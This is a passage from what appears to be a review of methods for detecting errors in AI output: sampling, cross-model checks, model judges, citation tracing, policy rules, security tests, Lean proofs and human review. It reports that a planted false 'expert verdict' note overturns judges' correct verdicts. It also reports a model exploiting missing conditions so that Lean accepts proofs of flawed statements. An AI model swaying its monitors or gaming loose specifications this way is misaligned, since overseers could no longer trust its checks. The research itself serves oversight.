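Althoubi also compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average across the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

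Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with model size. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more repeated errors. Moving to a larger model can therefore reduce the error rate while making repeated questioning less effective at finding the remaining errors.

#### Successors to semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning, so it is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Newer methods look for differences that this grouping misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on seven tasks. Depending on the task, 39% to 99% of the questions that led to a hallucination produced only one group of answers.

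| Method | What it measures | AUROC with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard semantic entropy | How the answers divide into groups | 0.48–0.62 |
| Von Neumann entropy | Degrees of similarity between answers | 0.54–0.77 |
| TopK | Token probabilities across all the samples | 0.56–0.81 |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities of one answer and its similarity to the others | 0.58–0.77 |
| Stacked | Both kinds of signal, combined by a trained classifier | 0.63–0.81 |

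The last three methods need token probabilities, and Stacked also needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The table shows one version each of CoCoA and Stacked. No method was best on every task, and the differences between the leading methods were often small enough to be due to chance. A company that can see only the model's text can use Von Neumann entropy, which raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts.

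Token probabilities also miss some confident mistakes. Among questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56% of those that led to a hallucination had a lower TopK uncertainty than a typical question answered correctly. Taking more samples or using a better formula cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, but a different model may have it.

### Comparing the answers of two models

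The simplest way to use a second model is to ask it the same question without showing it the first answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and a person can review the case.

Comparing models does not detect errors that they share, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. They found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the errors were independent. A second model can still catch errors that it does not share with the first.

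Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If shared errors were 3.5 times as common as that, both would be wrong on 3.5%, and the second model would be right on 65% of the questions the first gets wrong. It would also wrongly disagree with about 7% of the first model's right answers.

Tan and colleagues report much less overlap between two older models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error in every sample, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. They also trained probes to detect repeated errors made by a smaller Qwen model on science questions. A probe using the Qwen model's own internals had an AUROC of 0.83, and one using Llama 3.1-70B's internals as it processed the same answers reached 0.87. A company could use the second approach to check a commercial model,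 because it requires access only to the checking model's internals.

### What to give a model judge

A model judge is a language model that checks another model's output. Comparing answers works for short questions, but checking an agent that has taken 20 steps in a hospital's records may require a judge that can examine those steps. The judge can do this only if it receives the relevant evidence.

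Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured this with planted errors. The study used agents that look up patients' test results and submit medical orders in a simulated records system. The procedure was:

1. Collect runs in which the agent did everything correctly, and verify them.
2. Copy each run and insert one known error, such as a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check.
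3. Have the judge assess the correct and faulty runs separately.
4. Subtract the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged.

The last step gives a score called paired discrimination, which is different from AUROC. It is 0 for a judge that flags faulty and correct runs equally often, and 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no correct ones. The subtraction matters because a judge that flags every run has a detection rate of 100% but a paired discrimination of 0. Ghafouri also made harmless edits, such as adding a trailing zero to a number, to check that the judges were not reacting to any change at all.

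The study included 193 correct runs, 416 faulty ones and six judges. The evidence available to the judges made a large difference.

| What the judge could see | Paired discrimination, same final answer | Paired discrimination, changed final answer | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the patient records it received | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
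| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only "I ordered the potassium" cannot detect that the agent skipped the blood test that should have come first. The records also reduced false alarms, because the judge could use them to confirm correct actions.

Giving the judge the agent's reasoning lowered paired discrimination by 0.18 for misreported values, such as a blood result that differs from the record. A company using a judge should therefore give it the task, the actions and the original records, and test whether the judge does better without the agent's reasoning.

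The judge also needs a clear rule for what counts as an error. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge labeled a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation described a contradiction between a reported value and the record. Changing the general instructions had only a small effect, so it may be better to have the judge list every mismatch and have ordinary software flag the run if the list contains any.

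Medical training did not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, did worse than the original. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as in Tsui's tests of self-correction. Ghafouri inserted only one error per run into fairly short tasks. A team should include errors from its own records when it has them, especially those that earlier checks missed.

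### Why more judges add so little

Judges tend to miss the same errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Five independent judges that each miss a fifth of errors would all miss the same one only 0.03% of the time. In Ghafouri's study, combining all six judges raised paired discrimination from 0.81 for the best single judge to only about 0.85.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide how two short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the ground truth. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

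Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A group of judges is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On one set of texts, the panel was 78% accurate while its best member was 84% accurate, because weaker judges that shared the same mistakes outvoted it.

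These texts were often ambiguous, and people disagreed about many of them, so the panel might do better when there is a clear right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, found a similar overlap, with 21 combinations of models and prompts worth about 2.6 effective votes, but its panel still beat every individual judge.

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 when the judges came from the same model family and 0.34 when they came from different families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families about 1.5. Choosing a second judge from another developer therefore makes sense, as does measuring what it adds before adding a third. A different kind of check may add more, since people's judgments overlapped much less than the models' in Kohli's study.

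### Judges that follow a suggested verdict

A judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, search databases and inspect files. They first recorded each judge's verdict on whether an agent had completed a task, then repeated the assessment with a note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict.

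The note contained no evidence, but when it was false, it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run because of the note's claim that the agent had not met all the requirements.

In 67% and 75% of the verdicts that the note wrongly overturned, the two Claude models did a similar investigation and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the note's verdict instead. The note changed their verdicts more often in longer investigations. Even a hesitant comment from someone who had "only skimmed" the work changed about 10% of correct verdicts.

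A note that falsely reports success can lead the judge to approve an error it would otherwise have caught, and one that falsely reports failure can cause a false alarm. False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five sets of tasks.

Brown and colleagues added a line telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, false notes then overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. However, true notes also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

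The safest approach is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt until it has given its own. If a previous reviewer had a specific concern, the user can ask the judge to check it. Brown and colleagues found that asking a judge to check for a type of error had much less influence than saying the error was present. Reading the judge's explanation as well as its verdict can help, since the explanation may contain the correct conclusion.

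### Finding errors in radiology reports

Judges can perform well when the evidence they need is in the text. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on reports containing real mistakes by radiologists at a Chinese hospital. The mistakes included missing words, extra words and the wrong body part.

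The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of 1,431 errors. The researchers then compared it with people on 200 other reports, half of which had no errors.

| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Doctors from other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| People who were not doctors | 38% | 17% |

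The differences between DeepSeek-R1 and the radiologists are small enough to be due to chance, but the model was weaker at finding added text, such as a phrase left over from a template. It caught 53% of these errors, compared with 89% for the best radiologists. A senior radiologist judged 95% of the model's proposed corrections accurate.

Several features of the study made the task easier than checking an AI's diagnosis. The researchers excluded errors that required another look at the scan, so a report that wrongly called a tumor harmless in clear, consistent language would not have been in the test. They also drew the reports from records of corrections, which leaves out mistakes that nobody at the hospital had noticed. A senior radiologist made the final decisions on the ground truth, but the researchers used models including DeepSeek-R1 to suggest possible errors, which could have favored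 DeepSeek-R1 in the test.

Also, the errors came from people, so the model was not checking its own mistakes or those of a similar model. A hospital that uses AI to write its reports should repeat the test on those reports before assuming a judge will catch 83% of the errors.

### Comparing cost and false alarms

These studies used different tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show how much the cost and the number of false alarms can vary.

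| Check | Extra work per output | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Five samples from Apple's model, factual questions | Four more answers | 92% | 45% |
| Different versions of finance questions | Three more answers, plus writing the versions | 40% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B judging clinical agents | One review of the full record | 85% | 3% |
| gpt-oss 120B judging clinical agents | One review of the full record | 96% | 14% |
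| DeepSeek-R1 checking radiology reports | One review of the report | 83% | 3% |

The best judge depends on how common errors are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clinical runs are faulty. On average, gpt-oss 120B would catch one more of them than Gemma 3 27B but would raise about 110 more false alarms. If a clinician needs five minutes to check each false alarm, catching that extra error takes about nine more hours. This could be worthwhile for a dangerous overdose but not for a minor recording mistake.

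When errors are rare, most warnings are false, even from the judge with fewer false alarms. Ghafouri estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

Judges also differ in speed and price. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in 1,263 radiology reports and took 17.1 hours, or about 49 seconds per report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85% in 2.8 hours, or about 8 seconds per report. At the time of the study, DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and Claude cost $3. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the slower, cheaper model for quality checks that the radiologist does not have to wait for.

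## Checking against sources, records, rules and tests

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. A payment record or a published guideline is better evidence than a second model's agreement, because neither model produced it. Checks against such evidence range from finding a source for a claim to machine-checked proof. Finding a source works for almost any factual statement but leaves room for judgment. Machine-checked proof leaves almost no room for judgment but works only for precisely stated problems. Stricter checks generally answer narrower questions, and even the strictest can miss a mistake in the question itself.

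### Tracing claims to sources

Tracing a claim means finding a passage that supports it. Sánchez calls such a link a "receipt", since someone can check it without trusting the model. The procedure is:

1. Split the output into separate claims.
2. Find the source that each claim cites.
3. Confirm that the source exists and contains any words quoted from it.
4. Decide whether the passage supports every part of the claim.

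Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by matching quotes to their sources, which takes little computing power and is almost perfectly accurate. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder, because a person or another model has to read both.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions using US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked the quotes, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims.

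| Share of all claims | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Has a genuine quote | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| Quote supports at least part of the claim | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Quote supports the whole claim | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |
| Fully supported after a search for better quotes | 85.1% | 92.7% | 38.6% |

A program that only matched quotes would approve 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims, although the quotes fully supported just 37%. The researchers found full support for 85% of the claims when they searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, so most of the claims with incomplete quotes were not false. An incomplete quote is a reason to check a claim, but weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

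A citation can also link to a working web page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested models that search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

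Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives an example of a source that is on topic but does not support the claim. GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which use less current and send it in both directions. A busy reader who opened the link might see that the page was about defibrillators and check no further.

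#### How well software judges support

A company can use a model to check claims against the cited passages, but the model will miss many unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two fast commercial checkers on 29,320 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. Each checker caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones.

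If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, such a checker flags 67 of them and 99 supported claims. A person then has to read 166 passages instead of 1,000, but the checker misses 33 unsupported claims. When both checkers were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, though this covered only a fifth of the claims. Hobbs and Hinson's company develops a system that combines these two checkers with a third model. The system scored 79.5%, compared with 77% to 78% for the fast checkers alone, where the score is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught.

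Checkers can also disagree about how common unsupported claims are. *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a 2026 audit of Reddit's AI search tool, applied two checkers to the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% were flagged by both. An error rate measured with a single checker therefore depends partly on which checker is used.

Checking against a source can also miss plausible false additions. In *JuryProbe* (2026), judges given the correct reference text accepted 42 of 300 claims to which researchers had added false material that the reference did not mention. A checker should confirm that the source supports a claim, not just that it doesn't contradict it.

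The best way to improve a checker depends on how easy the evidence is to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced the errors of a system that searches for evidence and then gives a verdict. When the evidence was easy to find, the system had all of it in 56 of 62 errors, so better search could do little about those 56. In larger collections, the system had all the evidence in only 20 errors. The evidence was missing from the collection in 37 cases, and the search failed to find it in 28, where better search would have helped.

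Even perfect tracing shows only that a source agrees with the claim, so a wrong answer that cites last year's refund policy can pass.

### How citations affect the people who read them

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points to earlier research in which people found answers more credible when they had more citations, whether or not the citations supported the answers.

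Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how this affects medical decisions. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each took 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician:

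1. Answered without help.
2. Saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer.
3. Kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Whether they followed CORA depended heavily on whether its citations seemed to support it.

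| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---:|---:|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician was right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Apparent support was a useful signal on average. Three physicians rated the citations on each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support, and on 66% of the others. These percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, 13 of which had no apparent support. Flagging every answer without apparent support would catch 54% of the errors but also flag 15% of the correct answers. The other 11 errors came with convincing citations, and physicians were least likely to resist errors of this kind.

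The result for wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a plausible wrong answer might have persuaded them and also made its citations look better. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the answers. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from physicians thinking about each question twice.

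#### Citations in court files

A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but it still has to check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

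Researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and cites the case file, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, with up to ten minutes per case. Average accuracy on each requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, while average time fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
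|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough to sue | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Amount of the debt is proven | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Ownership of the debt is proven | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The study did not report whether students were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when a citation seemed to support it, so the weakness found with CORA could be present here too, despite the higher average. Both assistants also improved accuracy overall, CORA by the larger amount, so the studies conflict less than they seem to.

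Still, citations probably work better in the court task. If the question is whether a complaint states the date of the last payment, a quote containing the date answers it. By contrast, a textbook passage about a skin disease can be accurate and relevant without showing that a particular patient has that disease. A physician has to judge how the passage applies to the case, and may accept it just because it mentions the right disease or drug.

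The court assistant also selected its evidence before giving a recommendation. The model extracted quotes, software discarded any it could not find in the case file, and the model wrote its explanation from the rest. Students with doubts could open the full file. The researchers told the physicians not to consult other resources and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so a physician with doubts could rely only on the passages shown and personal knowledge.

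The case files averaged about 55 pages, and the assistant saved the most time when the relevant facts were scattered through them. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. But confirming that a quote is genuine doesn't show what the assistant left out. It retrieved only 4 or 10 pages per question, so it could miss a page that contradicted its quote.

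No one has directly tested any of these explanations yet. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which right and wrong answers appear with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations. This would show how much of the effect comes from the citations.

### Records and rules

A record lookup compares a claim with a stored fact, such as an order date or the amount a customer paid. Software can compare dates and amounts exactly, so a lookup requires less judgment than checking a claim against a source written in ordinary prose. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks AI-written clinical text against the patient's electronic record. Such a check can miss errors when the record is wrong or incomplete. If nobody entered a patient's penicillin allergy, an incorrect note of "no known allergies" will match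 the chart.

A rule can stop an action before it does harm. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) place a program between an agent and its tools. Before each action, the program applies written rules to the known facts and blocks the action if it breaks a rule. For example, a rule can block certain actions unless the right person has approved them. This works whether the agent misunderstood its task or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

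The protection works only if every action goes through the program, the rules match what the company wants, and the facts are true. An outdated rule applies the wrong policy consistently. For example, a rule that left out Revolut's fee waiver would have approved the mistaken £55 fee and rejected the correct answer.

#### A refund that passes every check

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. It refunds faulty items in full, including the delivery charge. If customers change their minds, it keeps that charge and 15% of the price. Its AI agent can pay refunds of up to $200 without approval.

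A customer paid $120 for headphones and $8 for delivery. Seventeen days after the headphones arrived, the customer writes, "The left side has died and I don't want them anymore." The agent records the reason as a change of mind and proposes a refund of $102.

| Check | An error it would catch | Result for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Record lookup: compare the order with the shop's database | Refunding someone else's order | Pass: the order exists and the customer paid $128 |
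| Policy rule: apply the return policy to the delivery date and recorded reason | Paying a refund after 45 days | Pass: it is day 17, and $102 is correct for a change of mind |
| Amount limit: compare the refund with the amount paid and the $200 limit | Paying $1,020 instead of $102 | Pass: $102 is below both |

The customer should have received $128. The checks miss the error because the agent supplied the reason, and the database does not show why the customer returned the headphones. The amount limit does not help because it only blocks refunds that are too high. The shop may also put the broken headphones back on sale.

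Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong, 35 because it uses the wrong order, date or amount and 15 because it misreads the reason in the customer's message. If the checks catch all 35, their detection rate is 70% and the residual error rate is 1.5%. Stricter limits on dates and amounts would not catch the other 15, because those errors come from misreading the message.

One solution is to ask the customer to confirm the reason before paying. The customer could then correct the mistake, but only if they read the question carefully. *CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents, has 53 fixed rules, including checks that the details an agent submits match those confirmed earlier.

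A model can also check the agent's interpretation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that uses code to check facts in the records and a model to answer questions that require reading the conversation. A model also writes the code and may misread a field or apply the wrong rule, so the researchers have the model review cases where the code reported violations and fix any errors it finds. They also drop questions that raise too many flags, since real violations are rare.

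*PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a model that reads the conversation before an agent changes a record. The agent should refuse in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and act in the other 26. A company should test this kind of check, like any model judge, on valid requests as well as invalid ones.

Fixed rules take little computing time to run. Most of the work is in connecting the records, writing the rules and updating them whenever the policy changes. Checking the conversation also requires running another model, which raises false alarms of its own.

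### Tests and security scanners for code

A functional test runs a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can show for certain that the program fails on that input, but a program that passes may still fail on an input that the developer never tried and an attacker might.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often working code is also secure. They started with 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and asked six AI agents to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability produced three tasks, which were to write a function, one or more complete files, and a larger part of the project, for 450 in total. Hidden functional tests checked whether the code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

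The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that passed both kinds of test on only 25.1%. The researchers repeated the experiment with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Passed both after the reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
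| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

These percentages mean that about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were vulnerable without the reminder and about 47% with it. The reminder is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it does not replace security tests.

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports YAML files. It wrote 33 tests of its own, and found and fixed a problem with damaged files. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all 4 security tests. It used a standard loading function that lets an uploaded file determine which Java objects the program creates, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer loader, and their code passed both sets of tests. Kimi-K3's own tests did not reveal the flaw because they checked only what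 the code was supposed to do.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), about 80% of the working code was vulnerable. Everyday code may be safer, since the study deliberately used difficult cases in which a vulnerability was known to be possible. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found a much lower rate on 48 other tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, wrote working code 94.2% of the time and code that was both working and secure 86.7% of the time, so about 8% of its working code was vulnerable. Because these results differ so much, a company cannot estimate how secure its code is from the share that passes functional tests.

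#### What scanners miss

A static security scanner reads code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause problems. A scanner with a rule about the unsafe YAML loader could flag Kimi-K3's mistake in seconds. It may also flag safe code that resembles a dangerous pattern, which someone then has to investigate.

Scanners are less useful when the flaw is a missing rule about who may do what. The refund page that shows a stranger's bank details may contain no dangerous function. To find the flaw, a scanner would need a rule that customers may see only their own orders. AI agents also do badly on this kind of problem. Across the six agents, 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety were both functional and secure, compared with less than 1% of attempts at tasks where the code might reveal private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer adds memory checks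 anyway, while deciding what to keep private requires thinking about how people will use the program.

Tests that attack the running program provide stronger evidence, but they take expert work. Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests inspected the program's source code, so code could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Security experts rewrote the tests with help from a model, and accepted them only if the vulnerable version failed the security test and the repaired version passed every test. These tests still cover only the attacks that someone thought to include.

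### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input. With a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the accepted axioms, so it rejects an invalid argument even if it is persuasive.

This is useful because AI-written proofs can look right and be wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which experts graded 200 AI solutions to open mathematical problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". Formalization can also repair mistakes. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof drafted by ChatGPT. Its authors used another AI system, Aristotle, to write the proof in Lean, and discovered only afterwards that the draft had a gap. Aristotle had already fixed the gap by changing one of the definitions,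 but the authors had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find out how.

The main drawback is the amount of work formalization takes. The three formal proofs in *LeanMarathon* run from about 4,000 to 14,600 lines. The method also doesn't work for many everyday tasks. For example, nobody can write a formal statement that captures whether a customer's complaint is justified.

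#### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker does not check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could therefore exploit missing conditions in two problems from the 100-conjecture study, L2 and L30.

L2 concerns smooth, strictly convex functions f of two variables. It uses the determinant of f's matrix of second derivatives, written det D²f, and a number a:

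w = (det D²f)^a

The function must satisfy an equation in which every term contains a second derivative of w. The problem claimed that, under a further technical condition, f must be quadratic whenever a lies outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. The researchers' version did not exclude a = 0. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so w is then constant, its second derivatives are all zero, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 for every f. The model could therefore use this function, which is not quadratic because of the x⁴ term:

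f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴

The example disproves the claim as written but says nothing about the cases where the equation imposes a real condition.

The question in L30 is whether a generalized surface that is extremely close to a smooth surface near one point must lie inside it near that point. The original problem required each part of the generalized surface to count a whole number of times, but the researchers left this condition out. The model started with a flat plane and added parallel planes at heights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with fractional weights of e^−4, e^−16, e^−64 and so on. The added planes come arbitrarily close to the flat plane without lying inside it, but their weights are small enough to meet the closeness requirement. Restoring the whole-number condition rules out this example.

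Lean accepted both answers. Khaitan and colleagues also checked whether their formal statements matched the written problems. One model translated each Lean statement back into English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes, and another compared the translation with the written problem. The comparison caught two errors in earlier drafts, including a missing condition in L30's formal statement. It could not catch the original omissions in L2 and L30, because the written problems lacked those conditions too.

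Sometimes even the original wording is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that settled one reading of a vaguely worded problem. Participants in an online forum then agreed on what the problem should mean, and the AI system solved that version too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes that mathematicians often exclude trivial cases without saying so, while a formal statement must exclude them explicitly.

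A Lean proof can also depend on facts it does not prove. Several of the successful proofs in the 100-conjecture study assume results from geometry that are not yet in Lean's mathematical library. The researchers list these assumptions so a mathematician can check them separately. Lean has already checked the reasoning, but the mathematician still needs to compare the final statement and its assumptions with the original problem.

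## How many errors people catch when they review

Many organizations have a person check an AI's output before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on how often the reviewer notices wrong outputs. Studies often lead with the reviewer's accuracy across all cases instead, but that accuracy can stay the same or rise while the reviewer catches fewer errors.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right. One reviewer approves everything. Another checks each output, corrects 30 of the 50 errors and mistakenly changes 38 correct outputs.

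| Per 1,000 outputs | Approves everything | Checks each output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs left alone | 950 | 912 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 |
| Final accuracy | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| Undetected errors | 50 | 20 |

The reviewer who approves everything has higher accuracy than the one who checks, but catches no errors. Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is still worthwhile unless wrongly changing a correct output does more than about 79% as much harm as missing an error. A useful study of human review therefore reports results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

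Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong output from an AI system, and "automation bias" to mean the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. People can also reject correct advice, and with a very accurate model this can cause more errors than overreliance does.

### People with and without AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Each question asked whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, which of two replies a user had preferred, or what the answer to a factual question was. The researchers chose types of question that both people and models often get wrong.

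Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer:

- **No help:** people answered without AI assistance.
- **Suggested answers:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- **Subtasks:** Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The person could edit these and had to answer the rest.

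The table splits the results by whether the model got the question right when it answered alone. The whole-number percentages can be calculated from the study's other figures.

| Accuracy of the human groups | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | No help | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
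| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Neither method changed overall accuracy by more than two percentage points. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right much less often when they had help. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get about 347 wrong. People would answer 127 of those correctly without help, but only 71 with suggested answers. On the questions Sonnet got right, the suggestions would add 48 correct answers, which offsets most of this loss in the overall accuracy.

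People who answered without help were right only half as often on the questions Sonnet got wrong as on those it got right. They saw no AI advice, so automation bias cannot explain the gap. Many of the questions Sonnet got wrong were probably hard for people too, and mistakes in the answer key could widen the gap by making both look wrong on the same questions. A company that measures its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases will therefore tend to overestimate how well they do on the cases its model gets wrong.

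#### How the help changed people's answers

In one example, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and participants had to pick the reply the user had preferred. All three people without help chose correctly. Sonnet generated an argument that the correct reply's closing question about a movie seemed out of place, and all three people who saw this argument chose the other reply. The question may have made sense in the earlier conversation, which the test left out. The argument was reasonable given the text Sonnet had, which is partly why it was persuasive.

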